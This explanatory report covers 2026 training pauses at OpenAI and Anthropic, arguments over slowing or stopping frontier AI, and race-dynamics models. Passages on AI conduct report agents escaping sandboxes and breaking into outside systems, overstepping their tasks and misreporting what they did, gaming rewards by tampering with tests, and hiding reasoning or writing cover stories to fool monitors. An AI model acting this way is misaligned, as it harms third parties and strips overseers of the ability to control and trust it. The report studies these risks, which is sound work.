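OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) made the wider slowdown public on 18 August. It disclosed a two-week pause in RL training on the latest models meant for release, but gave no start or end date. If the pause began with the shutdown on 20 July, it ended by about 3 August, two weeks before the announcement. The company's largest planned RL run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the run restarted on 28 August, so the hold lasted at least 10 days, and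 at most 39 if it began no earlier than 20 July.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, evaluations and product work continued. But Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's alignment work, said in August that the company was still "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast.

OpenAI said the new security work had come at "great cost". Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation probably cost $4 million to $15 million. That is small for a company of OpenAI's size, but the estimate excludes idle chips and lost research time. OpenAI also estimates that ongoing monitoring of its models takes about 20% as much compute as the activity being monitored.

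OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra over the model's hacking ability, though Astra had no part in the breach. On 7 August the company said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. Those rules required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

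By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, and said the model came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). OpenAI hadn't announced a release date before the delay, so customers may have waited less than 27 extra days.

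### Anthropic's halted tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but an error in an outside evaluator's setup had given it to them. On 4 August, the AI Security Institute reported another incident, from a test in which it had deliberately allowed internet access.

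Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own hacking tests. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The company told Axios that it needed the time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). By 31 August, both kinds of test and most of the reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better monitor. If the pauses began when Anthropic disclosed its incidents, the completed ones lasted at most 32 days.

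### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped RL training and internal use of its frontier models, then resumed both 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the incident to 2 September. That is probably a mistake, because the Press Trust of India's September report also gives the 20th and OpenAI would otherwise have waited more than two weeks to pause them.

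The incident may not have been the only reason. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* notes that news had recently broken of OpenAI's agents overstepping their tasks on US government websites.

To test its defences, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses, and it barred internet access during frontier training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a separate review earlier that year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production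 safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October. Training had by then been running for 22 days.

In late September, OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, an update it had planned to release in October. According to Bloomberg, the model had trouble staying within its authorised scope, and the company wasn't satisfied with how it told users what it had done. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to 28 September and reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns. Since customers also want a model that stays within its instructions, the cancellation isn't a clear case of a company giving up sales for safety.

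OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days later. Customers would have had GPT-6.1 in October, so they waited 17 to 47 days longer for an update. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI says the new model follows users' directions more closely when it makes documents and spreadsheets. That claim doesn't cover whether the model stays within its permissions when it acts on a computer.

### Anthropic's delay to its next model

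On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company wanted at least six more weeks to protect its model weights from theft and improve alignment, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. A move from November to January could mean a delay of up to 13 weeks, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the delay could be extended.

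Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Tech Trenches describes a narrower pause, covering some newer models until Anthropic has better systems for detecting misuse. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones, though safety research is exempt. According to Diario TI, Amodei presents these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Amodei (2026) still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

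Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and can't check when pretraining starts. It accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because the company's share prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But it points out that Anthropic still released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Delaying pretraining has little effect on current sales, and the commercial effect would come later, when the next model was due.

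### How much the record can support

Developers have mostly paused to fix the sandbox or the monitoring, then started again. OpenAI came closest to a permanent stop on safety grounds when it quarantined the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, but it had never meant to sell that model. Most of the models that developers dropped for good were commercial or technical disappointments. No developer has publicly given up on reaching a level of capability because it was too dangerous.

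Pauses this short barely change the forecasts. At a rate of 14 to 16 ECI points a year, stopping all progress for 11 days would reduce the year's gain by less than half a point, and stopping for six weeks would reduce it by 1.6 to 1.8 points. A much more capable model requires a gain of at least 17 points. The actual losses were probably smaller because other research continued, although a delay to pretraining could delay every later stage of that model's development.

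However, the sample is very small. Only four of the stops in training have ended: OpenAI's two-week pause, the hold on its largest run, its September pause, and Anthropic's pause in higher-risk RL, which has mostly ended. Even if one stop in four led a developer to abandon the work for good, four restarts in a row would still happen about a third of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). The cases also aren't independent, since three of them followed from events in the same few weeks of July and August at two companies.

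Nearly all of the dates come from the companies, which choose what to disclose. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May and that Google disclosed this only on 18 September, after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal. Companies could likewise keep a long pause private for months, or a decision not to pause after an incident.

A much more capable model could also have faults that nobody knows how to fix. Engineers thought they could fix or contain the faults behind the 2026 pauses, so the companies could set a standard and restart when they believed they had met it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that pacing means taking as long as needed to meet reasonable safety standards. If testers found that a much stronger model was deceiving them and nobody knew how to correct it, a developer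 that followed Toner's rule might have to wait for years. None of the 2026 cases tested whether a company would do that.

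## Should the next models be trained and released at all?

Some people at OpenAI and Anthropic think they may already face a fault that nobody knows how to fix. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (the news site Axios, 24 November) that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models. She cites more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates.

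### What the sources told Axios

According to these people, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and in internal tests staff have found them difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control. Some insiders expect to find a technical solution, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are.

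Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic confirmed that it has a model it can't control. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson also pointed to Anthropic's delay in pretraining. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that Axios printed no response from executives to the charge that they would put profit before safety.

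There is other evidence that stronger unreleased models exist. METR learnt of three at Anthropic, and a mathematician at the company used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers posed more than 150 years ago. But the claim that staff can't control these models rests mostly on the anonymous sources. Mills doesn't identify the models or describe the tests, and "difficult, if not impossible" could cover a model that escapes once in a thousand attempts or one that escapes every time. Inc. Russia points out that outsiders can't judge how great the danger is while the companies keep the models' characteristics secret. Worried employees also have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so two dozen sources can't show what most staff think.

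Some employees have said similar things under their own names. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and wasn't clearly on track to have one, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His colleague Samuel Marks, according to Fortune (2026), said researchers only have methods that "nudge" models towards better behaviour. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement about future systems, and neither man said Anthropic had already lost control of a model.

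### Why stronger models could be harder to check

The first technical reason for stopping is that stronger models are better at gaming their rewards. In reinforcement learning, the developer can only reward what it measures. If the developer scores a model's programs by running tests, the model can earn the reward by writing a good program or by tampering with the tests. A weak model may not find a way to tamper, but a stronger one finds more ways, including some the developer never thought of. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat any that work.

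Suppose honest attempts at a hard task succeed 10% of the time and cheating succeeds 60% of the time, but a monitor catches half of the successful cheats, which then earn no reward. Cheating is still rewarded 30% of the time, three times as often as honest work. For honest work to be rewarded more often, the monitor has to catch more than 83% of the successful cheats (1 − 0.1/0.6). If honest attempts succeed only 1% of the time, it has to catch more than 98%. Penalising the cheats that are caught lowers these thresholds, but training still favours any cheating that the monitor misses.

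The other reason is that developers who rely on reading a model's written reasoning may catch less cheating as models find more ways to cheat. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of cheating, usually with the help of another model. Mills' sources say that advanced models now reach complex conclusions while writing less down, and that some hide their reasoning entirely or write a "cover story" to get past the monitor.

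Researchers doubted the reliability of written reasoning well before 2026. In 2025, Anthropic put hints to the answers into test questions and checked whether models mentioned using them. Models that used a hint left it out of their reasoning about 75% of the time, according to IBTimes UK's *AI's 'Thinking' Text Is Hiding the Real Reasoning 75% of the Time*. Further training didn't raise the share that mentioned the hint above 28% on one test and 20% on another. Those models were much weaker, though, and using a hint takes little thought. It is harder for a model to leave out a plan for a break-in when it needs many written steps to work out that plan.

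OpenAI has publicly accepted a milder version of the problem. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, write in *People must remain in control of the future* that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. They want "monitorability" to be the main condition for going past the first shared limit on capability.

Neither problem has to be permanent. Anthropic's engineers caught Mythos Preview gaming its rewards early enough to undo the training. Researchers are also trying to read a model's intentions from the numbers inside it, so that they wouldn't have to rely on what it writes. The employees who want to stop doubt that these methods will keep working once a model understands the methods better than its supervisors do.

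### Releasing the models or keeping them inside

The companies usually answer that new models should be released with safeguards. In August, Anthropic said that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios. Supporters can point out that customers get models with stronger protections than those involved in the worst incidents. OpenAI had deliberately weakened the safeguards on the models that attacked Hugging Face in order to measure their hacking skills, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Release also gives defenders better tools. When Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview to a group of more than 40 organisations, it expected rivals to have similar models within 6 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). If Anthropic had withheld the model permanently,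 defenders would still have lacked it when rivals developed their own.

But someone seeking forbidden hacking help needs the safeguards to fail only once. Even at GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% refusal rate, a person who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, if each attempt were independent (1 − 0.915¹⁰). A company can ban users who keep trying, so the real figure may be lower. Outside testers used to get about five weeks to look for weak points in a model before release, but Axios reports that they now sometimes get as little as five days.

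Keeping a model internal stops customers from misusing it and gives safety researchers time to study it. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, favours something close to this. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he doesn't expect research to slow down but says companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that it had no plans to sell. Anthropic's staff used the model heavily for coding, long computer tasks and generating data.

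Anthropic's own spokesperson gave Axios the best reply: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The strongest model in the Hugging Face attack had never been on sale. An internal model can also have access to the company's code and training clusters, which no customer would get. OpenAI's Control Room system now lets staff track the computing jobs its models run and stop them quickly. That should help with a model that is careless or easy to spot, but it will help less with one that has learnt to make harmful work look routine.

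Keeping a model inside also costs the company less than it seems to, because staff can still use it to build the next one.

Some insiders prefer a compromise: selling only narrow products built on the model, for enterprise work, science or mathematics. A laboratory could ask for a proof or a drug candidate without open-ended access to the model, and the company could check each answer before sending it. The public would get some of the most valuable results, and the company would still earn money. But the general model would still run on the company's computers, and Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* notes that researchers consider even internal testing and use risky. Some narrow fields are also dangerous, since a biology product that can design a treatment might also help design a pathogen.

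Restricting access to a model also gives its developer more power. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* argues that deciding who gets to use frontier models is a new form of power, and that nobody has settled who should have it. If only a few approved firms could use a much more capable model, its developer would be choosing which companies succeed in every industry where the model mattered.

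These three options mostly govern what outsiders can do with a finished model. None of them deals with loss of control during training or internal use, even though Mills' most worried sources fear what the model itself might do.

### Slowing down

Amodei wants developers to pace themselves rather than stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he changed his mind over the summer because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown agents going far beyond their task. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that within 6 to 12 months, stronger agents with bad aims could build lasting botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

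Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn so much from the models they already have. This is a good argument if researchers mainly lack time, but it is much weaker if the important faults only appear in stronger models, since an extra year with today's models might not reveal them.

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei outlined legislation that would let the government block a dangerous model before its developer even used it internally. It would also impose a wait, possibly of 60 to 90 days, before a powerful new model could help develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. This wait would slow recursive self-improvement but not prevent it. Suppose a company trains a new best model every 90 days. With a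 90-day wait, each model could start helping with AI research only when its successor was ready, so the company would always be using the previous generation. With a 60-day wait, the company would get 30 days of help from each model while it was the newest, compared with 76 days under the 14-day rule that Anthropic has adopted for itself.

Altman and Brockman also want to keep building, but they go further than Amodei by arguing for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They write that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. But they don't say how monitorable a model must be to meet this commitment, so it is hard to tell which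 models it would rule out.

Employees at both companies have argued for slowing down in signed statements attached to a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Jeremy Hadfield, a research product manager at Anthropic, wrote that the speed of AI pressures developers to cut corners on safety. Some staff think the industry may soon build models that current safety methods can't contain.

Many safety advocates find all of this too weak. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social effects. But he objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes AI can be built safely. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but Mowshowitz doubts that the company would recognise when to stop, or that it would then do so.

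### Stopping

The argument for stopping is that nobody yet knows how to tell reliably whether a model is deceiving its developers, so a good test result could mean that the model is safe or only that it has learnt to pass the test. Waiting until a model misbehaves badly enough to settle the question could mean stopping too late. On this view, developers should stop at a level of capability they can still check, and continue safety research using the models they have.

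In October 2025, the Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Its signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wanted the ban to last until there was strong public support for the work and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would outlaw superintelligence permanently. Some of Mills' sources go further and want to end all training of new models, which would rule out a model 17 ECI points above today's best. Such a model might fall well short of superintelligence, and a ban on superintelligence would then allow it unless the law set a lower threshold.

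Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it can be done safely. Mowshowitz takes up a request from the writer Scott Alexander, who wants people in Amodei's position to say whether they would support an indefinite pause if it bound everyone. Such a pause would remove only the first of Amodei's reasons. If someone would support it, their objection is to a one-sided pause, and better ways to verify that others had stopped could change their mind. Anyone who still opposed it would need convincing about the risk itself.

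The benefits are a serious reason not to wait. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of an illness that doctors learnt to cure a few years later. But a small change in the risk of extinction can outweigh these benefits. About 8.3 billion people are alive today, so a one-year delay that lowered the risk by one percentage point would save 83 million of them on average. AI would save fewer people even if it prevented every death that year, because roughly 60 million people die each year. If the delay lowered the risk by only a tenth of a point, it would save about 8 million on average, and the lost cures might matter more.

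So the case for a stop depends heavily on how much a delay would reduce the risk. Someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate and thinks a year of research could remove a tenth of the danger has a strong reason to wait, but someone who puts the total risk at one in ten thousand doesn't, at least on this calculation. It leaves out future generations and the economic gains from AI. There is no agreed way to choose between those estimates.

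### Those who would carry on

President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Someone could accept this argument about rivals and still agree with Hubinger about the danger.

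Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. He said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026). If each company can recognise an unsafe model and hold it back, a general slowdown would also delay the safe ones. This argument relies on every company having reliable tests and acting on the results, which the employees doubt.

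Other critics think the systems people fear are far away. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He has long argued that predicting text doesn't give a system the understanding of the physical world it needs to reason and plan. If he is right, banning superintelligence now is much less urgent. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without human-level intelligence in every field, so his argument does little to address worries about hacking by the next models.

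David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to get regulation that would protect it from competitors. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) described the company's leaders as sincere, but the suspicion has grown since Anthropic's stock-market debut. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that the outside auditors Amodei wants would come from organisations with financial or personal ties to Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but doesn't discuss how to control the officials who could shut it down.

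These are good reasons to look closely at who writes the rules and who does the auditing. Rules that cost every developer the same amount hurt small ones most, and a slowdown would help whichever company was ahead when it began. But a long wait before new models could be used for AI research would also hurt Anthropic, whose staff rely on Claude for much of that work. A company's warning can also be true even if the company profits from it.

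A different complaint is that the companies' conduct doesn't match their words. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* pointed out that within about two weeks in June 2026, both companies warned that AI was outrunning regulation, released their most powerful models yet and filed to go public. In a debate that Albergotti covered, Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, said that Anthropic makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI. Amodei answers this kind of criticism by describing a "race to the top", in which a leading company that behaves responsibly attracts staff and customers, and rivals copy its practices to win them back. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Whether Anthropic reduces the danger overall depends on which effect is larger, and nobody has measured either.

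The employees who want training to stop are harder to accuse of making a sales pitch, because many probably own shares in their companies, which would be worth much less if it did.

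## Why would a race lead developers to spend less on safety?

Jeremy Hadfield complains that the speed of AI pressures developers to cut corners on safety. Even a developer who wants to be careful may do this, because time spent on precautions gives a rival a better chance of finishing first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this idea. The model leaves out almost everything about real companies, which makes it easy to see which assumptions produce the danger.

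### The model

A group of n teams competes to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which represents its talent, money and ideas. The value of c is random, and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

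The winner's AI works safely with probability s, where s is the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Suppose one team has capability 0.8 and safety 0.5, and another has capability 0.6 and safety 0.2. Subtracting safety from capability gives the first team a score of 0.3 and the second 0.4, so the less capable team wins, with an 80% chance of disaster.

Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's safe success is worth 1 − e, where e is the team's *enmity*. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 finds a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

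Suppose first that no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. We then look for a Nash equilibrium, which here is a safety level that no team would want to change if all the others had chosen it too.

Imagine that everyone has chosen s and one team considers lowering its own safety by a tiny amount ε. This changes the result only if the team was going to lose by less than ε, which happens with probability ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival raises its payoff from s(1 − e) to s, a gain of se, so the expected benefit is ε × se/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster, at an expected cost of ε/n. In equilibrium the two are equal:

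se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne)

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. If μ/(ne) is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(ne).

When μ = 1, two teams with e = 1 choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With four such teams, s falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75%. Two teams with e = 0.5 choose s = 1, and the chance of disaster is zero.

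The two teams with e = 1 each have a 50% chance of winning and, if they win, a 50% chance of doing so safely, so each team's average payoff is 0.25. If both chose complete safety, each would average 0.5. But a team that chose complete safety alone would win only one race in eight, and its average payoff would fall to 0.125.

### Why more information can raise the danger

Now suppose each team knows its own capability, x, but nobody else's. The same weighing of gains and losses gives:

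s = x/(en − e + 1)

At e = 1 the denominator is n, so the strongest possible team, with x = μ, chooses μ/n, the same level of safety every team chose when it knew nothing. All weaker teams are less careful. A team that knows it is weak doesn't expect to win, so it has little to lose by taking risks.

If every team knows every team's capability, the winner's safety depends on the gap Δ between the top two teams, and equals Δ/e (again capped at 1). Suppose e = 0.5, the leader has capability 0.8 and the runner-up has 0.6. The leader chooses safety s = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and scores 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. To match that score, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, for a payoff of 0.2. It gets the same payoff by letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5), so it has no reason to cut. If the gap were only 0.05, the leader would choose s = 0.1, and the chance of disaster would be 90% instead of 60%.

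Averaged over all possible capabilities, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Four teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge in the last row, where capability matters more. With private knowledge, a very risky winner is likely only if every team is weak, and the chance of that shrinks quickly as μ grows. With public knowledge, a very risky winner is likely whenever the top two teams are close in capability.

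Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because the most capable of five teams is less likely to be weak than the more capable of two.

### Luck and frustrated laggards

Taken at face value, these results are an argument against publishing figures such as OpenAI's log-perplexity record. But they assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two players. If the players' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability:

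1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

The number m is the race's *decisiveness*. A developer with a lead of 0.1 wins 62% of the time when m is 5, 73% when m is 10 and 99% when m is 50. Luck matters more when m is lower, so developers gain less by cutting corners and the race is usually safer.

Luck also affects whether publishing capabilities makes a race safer. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, enmity is 0.9 and m measures how reliably a small lead turns into victory. Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6, and more dangerous when m is above that. The case against publishing capabilities therefore depends on m, which they admit is hard to quantify.

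Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. American planners wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961, when they learnt the truth, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked cases like this to show how their model works, so the cases don't test it.

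In the original model, the loser's carelessness harms nobody. This assumption doesn't fit AI well, because even an unreleased model can do damage, as in the Hugging Face attack. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the outcome too, the race gets more dangerous. If both players' precautions count equally, enmity is 1 and neither player knows its own capability, each chooses half as much safety as before. This is because a winner's precautions now determine only half of the outcome, but still slow it down just as much.

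A close race may not be the most dangerous kind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two rivals who learn about a technology over time. In each period, a rival can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. A rival that is far behind waits, because it is unlikely to win even if it takes a large risk. But one that is somewhat behind, and strongly wants to avoid losing, may use a technology it barely understands. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better, so it would take less risk.

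Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, saw something similar when they had pairs of people play a race game. The players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. They chose unsafe development more often when they had fallen behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. Their position in the race affected their choices more than their general attitude to risk did. These patterns come from exploratory analyses, and players in a short game don't have a company's lawyers, safety staff or reputation to think about.

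### Safety research that leads to more risk

Even good safety research may not make a race safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Robert Trager and four co-authors in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and share it with every developer. Several years later, the systems in use are as risky as before, because developers have responded to the extra safety by building more powerful ones. Economists call this *risk compensation*.

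Suppose a company accepts a 5% risk, and a discovery cuts the risk from its planned model to 2%. It can keep the plan and accept the lower risk, or build a stronger model that brings the risk back to 5%. A company that releases any model meeting a fixed safety standard will tend to build the stronger one, even if it follows its own rules perfectly.

Stafford and colleagues find that safety research can even increase the risk of disaster. In one of their examples, with low enmity, both players always use their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Between about 17% and 20%, the player who is behind can be willing to hold back. Research that lowers the chance per attempt from 18% to 16% makes a disaster more likely overall, because that player no longer holds back. Modeling Cooperation considers such a reversal highly unlikely in practice, since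 in Trager's model it requires quite restrictive assumptions. More plausibly, developers offset only part of the research's benefit by taking more risks.

Developers can't respond to better safety methods by building a more powerful system if they are already building the most powerful one they can. Better methods then simply make their system safer, so safety research can help most when developers are careless. *Notes on risk compensation* also explains that a laboratory that has already fixed its plans can't respond to safety work that outsiders do afterwards. A discovery made just after a model has finished training should therefore make that model safer, but the developer can take it into account when planning the next one.

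### Fines, rewards and the chance of getting caught

The Anh Han and co-authors treat the race as a long series of rounds instead of a single choice. In *To regulate or not* (2019), companies earn money from their products in every round and also compete for a final prize. A company can develop safely, which costs it c, or unsafely, which makes it v times as fast. The companies share each round's market income, b, in proportion to their speed. With b = 4, c = 1 and v = 1.5, a company earns the following in one round:

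| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company is safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Company is unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a version of the game in which a company's payoff is 1.4 higher if it develops unsafely, whatever its rival does. The only downside comes later, as each unsafe choice adds to the risk the company faces.

A fine of more than 1.4 a round would remove the temptation. If the regulator caught only half of the unsafe companies, the fine would have to exceed 2.8. Rewarding safe companies could have the same effect, and *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) compares fines and rewards. Han and co-authors also consider customers refusing to use a product if they discover its developer was careless. In that case, a company with a safe rival earns less by being careless than by being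 safe if the chance of discovery is above 58% (1 − 1/2.4).

These figures exclude the final prize, which matters far more in a short race. A prize of 100 is worth 10 a round if the race lasts 10 rounds, but only 0.1 a round if it lasts 1,000. A fine that works while the goal is far off could therefore fail when developers think they are about to reach it.

Regulation isn't always worthwhile in this model. Each company earns 2 if both skip precautions but only 1 if both take them, because precautions cost money. Forcing both to be safe benefits society only if it prevents more harm than the precautions cost, and people disagree enormously about the size of that harm for frontier AI.

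### Does safety have to slow a developer down?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every unit of safety costs a unit of performance. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that AI systems may need some safety to be effective in the real world at all. To see how much this matters, let each unit of safety cost k units of performance, so that the score becomes c − ks. The equilibrium is then:

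s = μ/(nek)

If k is 0.5, two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 choose complete safety, and the chance of disaster with four teams falls from 75% to 50%. If safety doesn't reduce performance at all, no team has a reason to skimp on it.

In practice, some safety measures hold a developer back much more than others. Teaching a model to stay within its instructions can pay for itself, whereas OpenAI's monitoring uses compute and Anthropic's 14-day wait slows its research. A race is therefore likely to put the most pressure on developers to cut outside testing, containment and waiting periods.

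This assumes that developers weigh costs against benefits when they choose safety measures. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that they may not. For example, a company that adopts a measure because its staff insist on it might keep an expensive measure and neglect a cheap one that would do more good.

### Customers, courts and third parties

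A developer in the original model loses the prize if it causes a disaster but pays no further penalty. Suppose instead that the developer responsible also suffers a loss L, from lawsuits or departing customers, measured as a fraction of the prize. With e = 1, working through the same steps gives:

s = μ/n + L/(1 + L)

With two teams and μ = 1, a penalty worth half the prize reduces the chance of disaster from 50% to 17%, and a penalty equal to the prize reduces it to zero. With four teams, a penalty equal to the prize reduces the chance from 75% to 25%.

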